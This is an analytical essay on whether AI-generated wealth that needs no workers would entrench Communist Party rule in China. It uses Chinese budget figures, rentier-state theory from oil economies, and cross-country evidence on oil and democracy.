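# Would AI wealth that needs no workers harden Communist Party rule in China?

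## The question and the two arguments

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949 without ever facing a competitive national election, but it has still depended on the people it governs. They staff the factories and ministries, pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and mostly obey the law without being forced to. China had 1.405 billion people at the end of 2025, and 725 million of them had work, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

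If AI systems and robots came to do most of that work, the party could fund the state from the earnings of data centers and automated factories, and it might hand much of the policing to machines. What leverage would 1.4 billion people still have over the party-state (the party and the government, army and courts it directs)? Some writers on AI expect that leverage to vanish, and the party then to share less and repress more. Others reply that a rich party nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from its citizens, and so less reason to repress them.

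### Labor-independent AI wealth, and how far off it is

Both arguments concern labor-independent AI wealth, which is income that AI systems and robots produce with little human work and that a state can collect whether or not its citizens cooperate. If a translator uses an AI system to finish twice as many pages, the extra wealth doesn't qualify, because she creates it only while she keeps working. A warehouse without staff needs little human work, but its income may still depend on citizens' cooperation if its profits come from shoppers who live on wages. A pure case would be something like a power plant, a data center and a robot factory that supply one another, sell to buyers the state can count on, and pay a tax that a few officials can collect.

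China at the end of 2026 is a long way from this. Its minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng, put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. Gross domestic product that year was 140.2 trillion yuan, so the industry equaled a little under 1 percent of it. This ratio is rough because figures for an industry's size often count sales, which overstates its share of GDP, and they leave out what AI adds in businesses such as banks and steelworks, which understates it.

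But the industry grew by an estimated 40 percent in 2025, according to a research institute under the same ministry cited in Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). If that rate held while the whole economy grew at 5 percent, the AI industry would equal about half of GDP in about fourteen years. This is not a forecast, because few industries grow that fast for so long, although few have had a product that improves as quickly as AI does.

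China has more robots than the yuan figures might suggest. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts the number already at work at around 2 million. That is about one robot for every 360 employed people. The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029. Even if it grew by 10 percent a year and no old robots were scrapped, China would have about 4 million industrial robots by then, or about one for every 170 of today's workers. Most of these robots do a single task quickly and precisely, and people do the work between those tasks.

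Humanoid robots are supposed to fill those gaps. China shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, by an industry body's count in China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). An earlier report gave about 14,400 for all of 2025, but neither report disclosed its counting method, so the jump may be smaller than it looks. In factories, humanoids still work largely on trial lines. Separating two pieces of fabric remains a demanding test of their grip, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, describes production as running ahead of proven demand. The federation expects no mass adoption of humanoids as general factory helpers in the near or medium term. It represents makers of conventional robots, so it has a stake in the matter,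 but humanoids' limited factory use supports its forecast for now.

The party-state also does not act as if it could do without workers. On October 23, 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on AI and employment. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that they contain 18 tasks, including early warning of job losses and changes to income distribution. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) adds that AI is to go first to sectors that are short of labor or where the work is hazardous, and that local governments must "exercise prudence over the scope, intensity and pace" of its use in labor-intensive industries. In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) says that no body of this rank had asked so plainly for a slowdown before, but notes that the policy still strongly favors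 spreading AI. Many of the Chinese economists he surveys fear a spiral in which displaced workers spend less, and firms with weak sales then replace more workers to cut costs.

The guidelines fit two explanations equally well. The party might look after people because it needs their work, or because it worries about crowds of unemployed people in the streets. That worry could continue even if the party no longer needed workers.

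### Who rules China

China is a one-party state by law as well as in practice. The constitution makes Communist Party leadership the defining feature of the political system, and the eight other legal parties, all small, accept it. The Communist Party has about 100 million members, or one person in fourteen. Every five years it holds a congress, whose delegates elect a Central Committee of about 200 full members. The Central Committee then elects the Politburo, which has about two dozen members, and chooses some of them for the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's highest decision-making body. The Standing Committee that took office in 2022 had seven members, all men. Authority formally flows upward through these elections, but the top leaders settle the lists of names before anyone votes.

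Xi Jinping has been the party's general secretary since 2012. He is also president of the state and chairs the commission that commands the armed forces, which owe their loyalty to the party. The legislature removed the presidency's two-term limit in 2018, and Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022. The National Bureau of Statistics of China puts the party first even in its economic report on 2025, which opens by crediting the "strong leadership" of the Central Committee "with Comrade Xi Jinping at its core".

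Citizens vote directly only for people's congresses in townships and counties, and committees under party control vet the candidates. Each level of congress elects the one above it, up to the National People's Congress, the national legislature. Its nearly 3,000 deputies meet in full once a year and have never voted down a proposal from the leadership. Courts answer to party committees.

Whatever influence ordinary people have over the party-state comes from what they can withhold or disrupt, rather than from elections. They can strike, protest, petition, complain online, dodge taxes or work badly, and officials can delay carrying out orders. In November 2022 protests against the strict Covid controls broke out in several cities, and the government dropped most of the controls within weeks. It is hard to say how much the protests contributed, because the virus was already spreading despite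 the controls and the controls were hurting the economy.

### Four meanings of hardening

"Hardening" can mean a lasting move toward any of four things, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

- **More repression.** The party-state arrests, censors, watches or punishes more people, or does so more harshly.
- **Less influence for citizens.** What people want has less effect on what the government does. Nobody needs to go to prison for this. It would be enough if protests like those of 2022 stopped mattering.
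- **A narrower ruling group.** The leader needs the support of fewer insiders. Generals, provincial party chiefs and heads of state companies lose their say, and most citizens might not notice.
- **Rule that is harder to end.** The odds fall that the party ever loses power, whether through revolt, a coup, a split at the top or reform from within.

Repression and the difficulty of ending a regime's rule can move in opposite directions, though people tend to assume they rise and fall together. A government that could stop any armed uprising within minutes might let people publish what they like, so repression would fall even as its rule became harder to end. Repression may also rise as a regime weakens, because a government that senses it is losing control may imprison more people. The number of arrests is therefore a poor guide to how long a regime will last.

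### The hardening argument

A government that answers to no voters still has two reasons to build schools. Healthy, educated people produce more, and the state takes a share. Neglected people can also become dangerous. According to the hardening argument, a party that no longer needs its citizens' work will share less with them and repress them more. The argument starts with the loss of the first reason. If AI systems do the work, money spent on people's skills earns the state nothing, so the state spends it on chips, power plants and robots instead.

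The model for this is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes on its people's work. Proponents expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its wells, and it has to plan for the day the oil runs out. AI does not run out, and it could run the ministries and do the guarding too. Using AI as guards would also weaken the second reason for looking after people, since cheap surveillance and armed drones would make angry citizens less dangerous.

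In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) place the argument within a wider theory. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. For states, they trace this influence through three things that citizens supply.

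Taxes are the plainest way a state depends on its people. A state that relies on taxing their earnings has to keep them productive, and Kulveit and colleagues connect this need to the growth of mass education and political rights. They mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in schooling and the rule of law and the countries became democracies about two generations later. If AI systems produced most of the output, they would also produce most of the tax revenue, and the state would be under less pressure to keep its people productive.

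Citizens also serve as soldiers and police, which restrains a government in two ways. If it badly mistreats the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse orders, individually or together. Replacing them with machines would weaken both restraints, and a state that can predict unrest could stop it before it begins.

The third thing is legal compliance and the human judgment used in applying the law. Keeping order and collecting taxes depend on most people complying willingly. Officials and judges also adapt rules to individual cases, which keeps the law somewhat connected to ordinary life. AI systems that drafted, interpreted and enforced the law would weaken that connection.

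Kulveit and colleagues doubt that redistribution, the obvious remedy, would be enough. The state gains leverage over citizens who live on its payments, and they have none over it. In the milder of their two scenarios, people live in some comfort, with less crime and better public services, but have no real say in how they are governed. In terms of the four meanings, citizens have lost their influence and rule is harder to end, but repression in the everyday sense may be modest.

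This is an argument about incentives. For states, Kulveit and colleagues support it with historical examples and the comparison with oil. They offer no formal model or statistical test, so much of the argument's strength depends on how oil states have behaved.

### When the state is already authoritarian

The argument is general, and much of it reads as a warning that democracies could lose their elections and civil liberties. China has no competitive elections, which can support more than one answer to whether AI wealth would harden Party rule.

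If the state stopped depending on its people's work, the loss would be more serious in China than in a democracy. Voters whose work has become worthless still have the vote, at least for a time, and could use it to claim a share of the new wealth. Chinese citizens have only the informal leverage of being needed and being able to cause trouble. Kulveit and colleagues stress that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that the threat of an uprising or a coup restrains them. If automation removed those restraints in China, citizens would have no formal power to fall back on.

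The loss to China would also be harder to see, because China has no democracy to break down. It would lose the chance to democratize as South Korea and Taiwan did, and nobody can be sure that it was heading that way.

The prediction about repression becomes less certain. The party-state already censors the press, jails dissidents and watches its citizens closely, so it could loosen its control as well as tighten it, whereas a liberal democracy has little room to loosen.

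### The security argument, and why outsiders care

The security argument takes up that last possibility. It holds that rulers repress because they fear losing power, so rich rulers who know they cannot be overthrown will repress less. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this argument to a party with superintelligent AI. In its scenario, the party's tiny drones could disable anyone who turned violent, which would make dissident talk harmless. Its author concedes that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed.

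Both arguments assume that AI would make the party very hard to remove, but they differ on repression. The security argument gives no reason to expect that people would have influence, and the essay's author concedes that free speech may not be worth much to people if it cannot change anything.

The question matters to people comparing an AI transition led by China with one led by the United States. The transition is the period in which AI takes over most economic and military work. The comparison affects policy, such as how hard to try to keep advanced chips out of China. Repression is a standard reason for preferring an American lead. That reason is weaker if repression would fade once the party felt safe, and much stronger if AI wealth would deepen repression and make it permanent. But repression need not decide the matter. The essay's author tentatively expects a secure party to allow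 somewhat more personal freedom than it does today, yet still prefers an American lead. This is mainly because liberal societies seem better at moral progress and because more of the research on controlling advanced AI happens in the West.

Others disagree about what the party would do with the money. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an April 2025 online discussion of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work), one participant expects the party to spread the gains more evenly than American billionaires would. Another answers that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters, unlike Chinese citizens, could change course every few years while the technology spreads.

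A third participant objects to comparing American AI with Chinese AI, because the choice is rarely between the two. On this view, it is more often between China reaching the same point a few months after the United States and reaching it a little later still. If so, the party will probably gain this kind of wealth whichever country leads.

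## What the Chinese state lives on, and how far AI income would resemble oil

The argument that AI wealth would harden party rule assumes that the party-state needs its citizens' earnings today. Most of what the state gets from people's work comes by routes other than personal income tax. That tax is the most visible one on earnings, but it raised 1.62 trillion yuan in 2025, about 4 percent of what the government collected, so on its own it hardly supports the assumption. How much AI would have to earn before the party could do without the workers depends on the other routes.

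### Where the money comes from

China has four public budgets: one for taxes and fees, one for land sales and similar funds, one for the profits that state firms hand over, and one for social insurance. The four totals in the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) add up to 37.9 trillion yuan, or 27 percent of GDP. This sum excludes the 2.9 trillion yuan that the government pays into the insurance funds, which would otherwise be counted twice.

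The table's 2025 totals for individual taxes and for land come from SinoInsider's *Debt illusion and fiscal red lights in China’s 2025 fiscal data* (2026), a commentary that is hostile to the party but reprints the finance ministry's numbers. The changes for 2026 come from 央视新闻's *财政部：今年1—10月全国一般公共预算收入195671亿元* (2026), the state broadcaster's copy of the ministry's latest release. That release does not cover social insurance or state firms' profits.

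| Source of revenue | 2025, trillion yuan | Share of total | January–October 2026, change on a year earlier | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social insurance contributions | 9.12 | 24% | no figure | Mostly wages |
| Domestic value-added tax | 6.89 | 18% | +5.3% | Spending |
| Land sales | 4.15 | 11% | −25.8% | What home buyers can pay |
| Corporate income tax | 4.13 | 11% | +5.9% | Profits |
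| Fees, fines and other non-tax revenue | 3.97 | 10% | −0.2% | Mixed |
| Excise on goods such as cigarettes and fuel | 1.69 | 4% | −3.3% | Spending |
| Personal income tax | 1.62 | 4% | +22.9% | Wages, share sales and dividends |
| State firms' profits | 0.85 | 2% | no figure | Profits |
| Everything else | 5.50 | 14% | no figure | Mixed |

If a worker earns 8,000 yuan a month, her employer pays 16 percent of that into the state pension system and she pays 8 percent, a total of 1,920 yuan. Her income tax is about 70 yuan at most, because the first 5,000 yuan are exempt and the lowest rate is 3 percent. If she spends 3,000 yuan on goods that carry the standard value-added tax of 13 percent, about 345 yuan of that is tax. The state gets more than 2,300 yuan a month from her job, and only 3 percent of it is income tax.

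The country as a whole also draws much of its revenue from workers and households. Social insurance contributions and personal income tax supply 28 percent. Value-added tax and excise supply another 23 percent, and households bear much of both when they shop. Land sales depend on households too. Local governments sell developers the right to build on state-owned land, and developers bid according to what they expect families to pay for apartments out of wages and mortgages.

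Together these sources make up about three-fifths of revenue. That figure somewhat overstates the dependence, because the state refunds value-added tax to exporters and some of the income tax falls on investors. But it also leaves out corporate profits, many of which come from selling to wage earners.

The government depends on social insurance contributions, even though they go on pensions and medical bills and so are arguably not the party's to spend. If the contributions stopped, it would have to find 9 trillion yuan a year elsewhere or cut the pensions of several hundred million people.

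Income of this kind can fall quickly. Land sales brought in 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 and less than half of that in 2025. Even the 2025 figure overstates what local governments gained, because they spent 4.7 trillion yuan that year on costs tied to land, such as compensating the people they moved.

The taxes that are growing depend less on wages. The Ministry of Finance attributes the 2025 rise in personal income tax more to share sales and dividends than to earnings from work. *逼近20万亿元！详解前10月全国财政数据* (2026), an analysis by the financial news group Yicai, attributes the 2026 rise to busy stock markets and stricter collection. Cheng (2026), in *China's Fiscal Revenue Returns to Growth, but Spending Remains Weak*, adds tax payments on offshore trusts.

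第一财经 (Yicai) credits the growth in corporate income tax partly to demand for AI computing and advanced memory chips. The total increase across all industries was about 230 billion yuan in ten months, well under 1 percent of a year's state revenue. The firms behind it still employ many people.

The state also borrows. The 2025 budgets included a deficit of 5.66 trillion yuan and a further 6.2 trillion in special bonds. Much of this money comes from household savings through the banks. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told Patel in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics* that capital controls keep most savings inside the country, state banks pay about 1 percent on deposits, and the deposits help finance local government funds that invest in favored industries. The wages people save therefore help fund machines that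 might later replace workers.

### How much AI income would make China a rentier state

Giacomo Luciani, an Italian political economist who helped develop the theory of the rentier state in the 1980s, proposed the usual test. He distinguished states that rely on domestic production from states that mainly distribute income from abroad. He put a state in the second group if more than 40 percent of its revenue comes from oil or other foreign sources and its spending is a substantial share of GDP.

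China's public spending is about a third of GDP, so it meets the second condition. Income that AI earned inside China would never meet the first condition, however large it grew, because it would not be foreign. The calculation here uses only Luciani's number. That number is a convention; Okruhlik (1999) notes in *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition* that scholars also measure dependence on such income against GDP or foreign exchange earnings.

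Let *a* be the share of GDP that consists of labor-independent AI wealth ("AI income" for short), *t* the fraction of it that the state collects, and *s* the fraction that the state collects from the rest of the economy. AI then supplies 40 percent of revenue when

*ta* = 0.4 × (*ta* + *s*(1 − *a*)), which gives *a* = 2*s* / (3*t* + 2*s*).

The state now collects about 27 percent of GDP, so *s* is 0.27. If it took 25 percent of AI income, the standard rate of corporate income tax, AI income would have to reach 42 percent of GDP. That is about 59 trillion yuan in an economy the size of China's in 2025, or roughly fifty times the official figure for the core AI industry. Even this comparison understates the gap, because today's AI industry relies on human work.

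| State's take from AI income | AI share of GDP needed if the rest of the economy yields 27% | AI share of GDP needed if the rest yields 13.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 55% | 38% |
| 25% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 26% | 15% |
| 80% | 18% | 10% |

The last column is there because automation could shrink the old sources of revenue while the new one grows. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labor can raise, as a share of GDP: (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)). α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 1, labor taxes can raise at most 38 percent of GDP when capital owners receive 40 percent of income, and 9 percent when they receive 90 percent.

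AI income could cross the threshold in two ways. It could add to existing revenue, or it could be what remains after payrolls and house prices collapse. In the second case, if the state took 25 percent of AI income and the rest of the economy yielded half as much revenue as now, total revenue would be only about 17 percent of GDP. The argument that AI wealth would harden party rule concerns a party with money to spare, and this government might be short of money unless GDP had grown a great deal.

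China would also still get 60 percent of its revenue from elsewhere on crossing the line. The Arab oil states of the 1980s were far beyond it. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi 1987) reports that oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue and contributed 60 to 80 percent of GDP. On the same formula, China would reach 90 percent only if AI income were 91 percent of GDP at a 25 percent take, or 75 percent of GDP at an 80 percent take. Ownership is therefore important, because a state becomes as independent as Kuwait was only if it keeps most of the money.

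### Why income from abroad mattered

The Egyptian economist Beblawi insisted that a rentier state's income must come from abroad. "Rent" here means income from owning something scarce, rather than from working or running a business. If a landlord class lives on rents from inside the country, other people there must produce enough to pay them, and the state has to deal with those producers. When foreigners pay for oil, the state can be well funded even if nobody at home produces much.

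AI income would break the link between those two statements. It would arise at home, in a very productive economy that needed few workers. A factory worker in Henan might have no more part in producing it than in producing income from abroad. Foreign origin was only a sign that a government could ignore its own producers, and AI could make most of them unnecessary without any foreign money. AI income therefore supports the hardening argument more than a strict reading of the definition would suggest.

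Even a small share of China's workforce could be a lot of people. In the oil states Beblawi described, only 2 to 3 percent of the labor force worked in producing and distributing the oil wealth. The same share of China's 725 million workers would be about 15 to 22 million people, including the scarce engineers whom the party would have to keep loyal.

### Who would own it

An oil state usually owns the oil. Okruhlik, in a study of Saudi Arabia, defines a rentier state partly as one where the money goes directly to the government and not to companies or individuals. China's AI income would first go largely to private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

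For now the state taxes such firms lightly. Tax and fee cuts and refunds for technology and manufacturing came to 2.86 trillion yuan in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China. That equals 16 percent of all the tax the country collected. Qualifying high-tech companies pay corporate income tax at 15 percent instead of 25, so the top row of the table is closer to current practice than the second.

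The party's control over these companies goes well beyond its share of their profits. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name a director. The stake earns very little, but the director is present when the company makes decisions. Shih told Patel that every major Chinese internet company has people who can shut a service down if the party requires it, and that he is "all but certain" DeepSeek has them too. He was talking about censorship, but a party with that access would have little trouble finding out what a company earns.

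The state can also get money without passing a tax law. During a regulatory crackdown in 2021, Tencent and Alibaba each pledged 100 billion yuan to social causes that the party favored. Local governments also own stakes in AI companies, especially in hardware, through the funds Shih described. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) counts public ownership alongside taxation because taxes alone understate what the public could claim from AI in places like Singapore and Abu Dhabi, where the state holds large investments.

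Profits from AI can also leave a country more easily than oil can, because a company can choose where to book its licenses and cloud contracts. According to the same paper, countries that host the laboratories and data centers can capture the money more easily. China hosts both, and its capital controls make it harder to move profits out.

Private ownership would therefore delay the party's access to AI income without preventing it. Unlike owners in a democracy, owners in China cannot challenge the party in court or finance a rival to it. They are protected for now because the party wants their help. Xi met business leaders, including DeepSeek's founder, in early 2025 and urged them to speed up, and confiscating their profits would discourage them from doing so. That protection would weaken if AI systems could run and improve the companies without their owners.

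The provinces might lose money before the founders do. Land revenue goes mainly to local governments, whereas the central government kept 2.63 trillion of the 4.13 trillion yuan of corporate income tax in 2025. A shift from land sales to taxes on profits therefore moves money toward Beijing. Shih dates the center's grip on taxation to 1994, when it took over value-added tax, and thinks the end of the land boom has left localities highly dependent on the central government. In the first ten months of 2026, central revenue grew by 7.5 percent and local revenue by 2.9 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's fiscal revenue maintains steady growth on higher tax receipts* (2026). If AI income also went mainly to Beijing, provincial party chiefs would have less to bargain with, and party rule would harden in the sense that the ruling group would be narrower.

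### Would there be profits to collect?

Oil is profitable because cheap oil fields are scarce. A Saudi well can produce a barrel for a small fraction of its selling price, and a rival cannot copy the well. AI models are much easier to copy. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Shih mentions colleagues who downloaded one and run it themselves. They pay for a computer and electricity but pay DeepSeek nothing.

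If several good models are free, competition pushes the price of using one down toward the cost of running it. Customers then get most of the benefit, leaving little profit to tax. Some profit would move to whatever stayed scarce, perhaps chips, electricity or a platform with a billion users, but the scarce thing might not be in China.

Chinese industrial policy makes thin profits more likely. As Shih explained to Patel, state banks will lend to a company in a strategic industry even if it rarely makes money, as long as it produces what the government wants. This lending helps China build a lot of robots, but it holds down corporate income tax revenue because it also keeps rival producers alive and prices low.

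Competition therefore weakens the comparison with oil as a source of state revenue. A China full of capable, nearly free AI might have enormous output and a government that still depended on value-added tax. If the state kept collecting 5 percent of AI income, AI would have to make up 78 percent of GDP to reach Luciani's threshold.

However, a low price helps a party-state that uses AI itself. If a model that costs almost nothing does the work of a tax office, the party needs less revenue. Cheap AI therefore strengthens the part of the argument for hardened party rule that concerns officials and police, even where it weakens the part about money.

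### What the machines need

China's AI companies still want foreign chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times, and it also restricts sales of the machines that make them. Because chips go out of date within a few years, AI income needs constant reinvestment, unlike income from a producing oil field, and a long interruption in the chip supply would hurt it.

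But this dependence on imported chips does little for Chinese citizens. It gives leverage to Washington and to companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands, which may use it for purposes unrelated to how the party treats its own people. The chip shortage is a reason to expect AI income to arrive later. A continuing need for imports would not make the party more answerable at home once that income arrived.

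Oil eventually runs out, whereas AI income could grow each year as the systems improve and build more of their own equipment. A ruler who expects that growth has less reason to keep a skilled workforce in reserve. But competition could cut AI income sharply, so it might not be steadier than oil income from year to year.

### Who would buy the output?

Foreigners buy most of what an oil state produces, so Japan would still buy Saudi oil if Saudi workers lost their jobs. Chinese people would buy much of what AI produced in China, and they would do so with their wages. Many Chinese economists fear a spiral of falling wages and spending. That would also reduce tax revenue, since value-added tax receipts would fall with spending and corporate income tax receipts would fall as companies sold less.

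Exports could make up part of the loss. Net exports contributed 1.6 percentage points of China's 5 percent growth in 2025, against 2.6 points from consumption, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. Income from selling AI's output abroad would count as foreign income in Luciani's sense, making China more like the oil states. But China's surplus in goods trade that year was 8.5 trillion yuan, about a seventh of the 59 trillion in the example. Other countries already complain about the surplus, and they will have AI and robots of their own. The state also refunds value-added tax on exports, so it would have to collect its share from profits.

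The government could also pay people to keep shopping. That would help companies, but it would not make households a source of revenue. If the state gives someone 113 yuan and she spends it on goods with 13 percent value-added tax, the state gets 13 yuan back. It can recover part of the other 100 only by taxing the seller's profits. Private firms would like to keep people who live on such payments as customers and might lobby for the payments to continue, but the treasury could save money by ending the payments.

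Or the buyers might not be households. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages, according to Irwin and colleagues. In the first, labor's share of income falls steeply but people are still the main consumers. In the second, AI systems also consume most of what the economy produces, as chips, power plants and more robots. A party-state could push the economy toward the second stage by ordering weapons and data centers instead of consumer goods.

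The need for customers is therefore the strongest difference from oil, but it may be temporary. Even if the party needed hardly anyone's work, letting household incomes collapse would damage its own revenue during the first stage, but not during the second.

### Taxing AI output

How much of this income the party collects depends partly on which tax it uses. Of the taxes Irwin and colleagues compare, a higher corporate tax is easy for governments to check but may discourage innovation. A levy on companies that replace workers with machines is harder to enforce, because officials have to establish why somebody lost a job.

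They prefer a token tax. Tokens are small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly bill by the token. A 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to a $1 charge. Cloud companies would check the count from outside, apply an average rate if that failed, and inspect the model's workings as a last resort. Only final consumers would pay, so the tax suits the stage in which people still do most of the buying. How to tax models that users run on their own computers is unsolved, and this would be a large problem in China because of its openly published models.

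Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such a tax soon, before they lose the incentive. This is sensible advice where voters can insist on how the government spends the money. In China, the same tax would give the party a new income from a few large cloud companies, and its design would not require the party to share any of it with the public.

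## What oil income has done to authoritarian states

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of the hardening argument, because their rulers have relied for decades on income that few citizens help produce. Political scientists have often compared them with other countries and still disagree about how much oil changes a government. Oil's effect on rulers who already faced no competitive elections is more relevant to China than its average effect across all countries.

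### How the theory began

In the early twentieth century, economists used the term "rentier state" for European countries that lent to foreign governments. Hussein Mahdavy gave it its present meaning, a state that receives substantial rents from foreigners, in a 1970 study of Iran. Beblawi and Luciani developed the idea in a 1987 book, in which Luciani argued that people who pay little tax are less likely to demand representation.

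Earlier studies of oil and authoritarian rule drew mostly on the Middle East, where nearly every oil-rich government had been authoritarian since independence. Evidence from that region alone could not show whether oil, religion or colonial history was responsible. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) therefore compared countries around the world. It also sorted the existing explanations into three mechanisms, some of which AI income would reproduce much better than others.

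### Three ways oil could protect a ruler

Oil money can reduce people's demand for a say in government, which Ross calls the rentier effect. A government with oil can keep taxes low, so people care less about how it spends the money. It can also hand out jobs and subsidies, and absorb or crowd out groups that might have become independent, such as business associations. Among the cases Ross collects, Mexico is the closest to China because a party ruled it rather than a royal family. Several scholars think the oil boom of the 1970s helped that party stay in power, and the party kept the presidency until 2000.

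The argument about taxes draws on the history of England and France, where rulers who needed money had to grant representation. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist, objects that heavy taxes in that region led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy. China supports his objection. The party-state taxes people, mostly in ways they barely notice, and has never offered representation in return, so AI income could not do much to weaken such an exchange there. The party also already licenses or supervises most organized groups, so AI income would mainly give it more money to spend, if the state managed to collect it.

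Oil income can also pay for more soldiers and police. Through this repression effect, a government can resist democracy even if its citizens want it as much as people elsewhere do. The Republic of Congo used its oil revenue in the 1990s to build up the army and train a presidential guard. AI income could pay for security forces in the same way, even before AI replaced any of their members.

The modernization effect is that oil can make a country rich without the social changes that economic growth usually brings. Normally, people move into factories and offices, where they learn skills that employers and governments need, and this makes them harder to ignore. Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist who studied how values change as countries develop, pointed out that if wealth alone produced democracy, Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies.

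China differs from most oil states because its people have already moved to the cities, gone to school and worked in industry. AI would therefore break up an existing organized workforce rather than prevent one from forming. Laid-off workers would still know how to run a group chat and read a contract, so some of their ability to organize would last for a generation, but they could no longer stop production by going on strike. It is uncertain how much political influence they would lose, since four decades of industrial growth have not brought China democracy.

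### Kuwait and Norway

Before oil, Kuwait's ruling family depended on customs duties and on loans from the merchants who ran the pearling and shipping trades. This gave the merchants bargaining power, and in 1938 they pressed the emir into accepting an elected council, though he dissolved it within the year. Oil exports began in 1946, and the emir no longer needed the merchants' money. Jill Crystal's study of the Gulf found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. In Kuwait, the ruling family kept them rich by buying their land at generous prices and protecting their businesses, and they largely withdrew from politics. The state gave other citizens free schooling and health care, and came to employ most of those who had jobs.

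So far this history fits the hardening argument almost exactly, at least for citizens' influence. But in 1962 Kuwait adopted a constitution with an elected assembly, which became the strongest in the Gulf and in 2006 voted to remove an ailing emir. One likely reason for creating the assembly is that Iraq had claimed the whole country in 1961, which gave the ruling family cause to want its citizens' loyalty. A ruler may need his people for something other than their taxes. The assembly was never secure. Emirs suspended it in 1976 and 1986, and again in May 2024 for up to four years, and oil money kept arriving each time.

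Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for generations when it found oil in 1969. By 1995 its fuel exports equaled 13 percent of GDP, slightly more than Iran's in 1983. The state takes 78 percent of oil companies' profits, saves most of the money in a fund and spends only a small part each year. It also taxes earnings heavily, so it still depends on people who work. Norwegian voters could insist on these rules because they had power over the government before the oil arrived. Kuwaitis lacked that power when their country began earning oil income, and Chinese citizens would lack it if an AI windfall came.

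Neither country was much like China when it struck oil. Kuwait was a small trading port, and today about two-thirds of its residents are foreigners whom the state can deport if they cause trouble. China's displaced workers would be hundreds of millions of citizens, whom the state could not deport.

### What the first worldwide test found

Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, giving 2,183 yearly observations. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured oil by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He then related each country's score to its fuel and mineral exports five years earlier, controlling for income per person, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and the country's earlier score.

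Each additional percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. For a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, that means a score 1.5 points lower. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and farm goods did not. This contrast matters for AI because farm exports are also raw materials sold abroad, but unlike oil, they take many workers to produce and the income goes mostly to private sellers.

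As an illustration only, we can put AI income into the same equation. Suppose it reached 42 percent of GDP, as in the earlier example of a China that met Luciani's threshold. If it acted like oil exports, the score would again fall by about 1.5 points. But the score also rises by 0.92 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income per person, so the two effects would cancel if AI also made China nearly five times as rich per person.

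AI might make a large country five times as rich, which oil rarely does. But it is doubtful that higher income would offset the political effect of wealth that needs no workers. Income is correlated with democracy in these data probably in part because growth usually brings factory and office jobs, and growth from AI would eliminate those jobs.

Ross tested each mechanism by adding a measure of it to the equation. If oil harms democracy by keeping taxes low, for example, oil's estimated effect should shrink once the equation accounts for taxes.

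| Measure added to the equation | Change in oil's estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share of revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods | 17% smaller |
| Government consumption as a share of GDP | 7% smaller |
| All government activity as a share of GDP | No change |
| Military spending as a share of national income | 6% smaller |
| Soldiers as a share of the labor force | 7% larger |

None of these mechanisms accounts for even a fifth of the effect. They may be stronger than they look, because the measures are crude and an army's budget is a poor guide to the secret police. But the argument that AI will harden party rule by ending the need for taxes relies on a mechanism that explained only a small part of oil's effect, and the link between taxes and democracy faded when Ross allowed two or three years for it to appear.

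The results on modernization are harder to interpret. Countries with more people working in industry tended to be more democratic, while secondary and college enrollment made no measurable difference. If that held for China, schooling would not make up for the loss of industrial jobs. However, the job figures covered only about 75 countries, and in that smaller group oil had no clear effect. Ross calls his tests of the mechanisms suggestive rather than conclusive.

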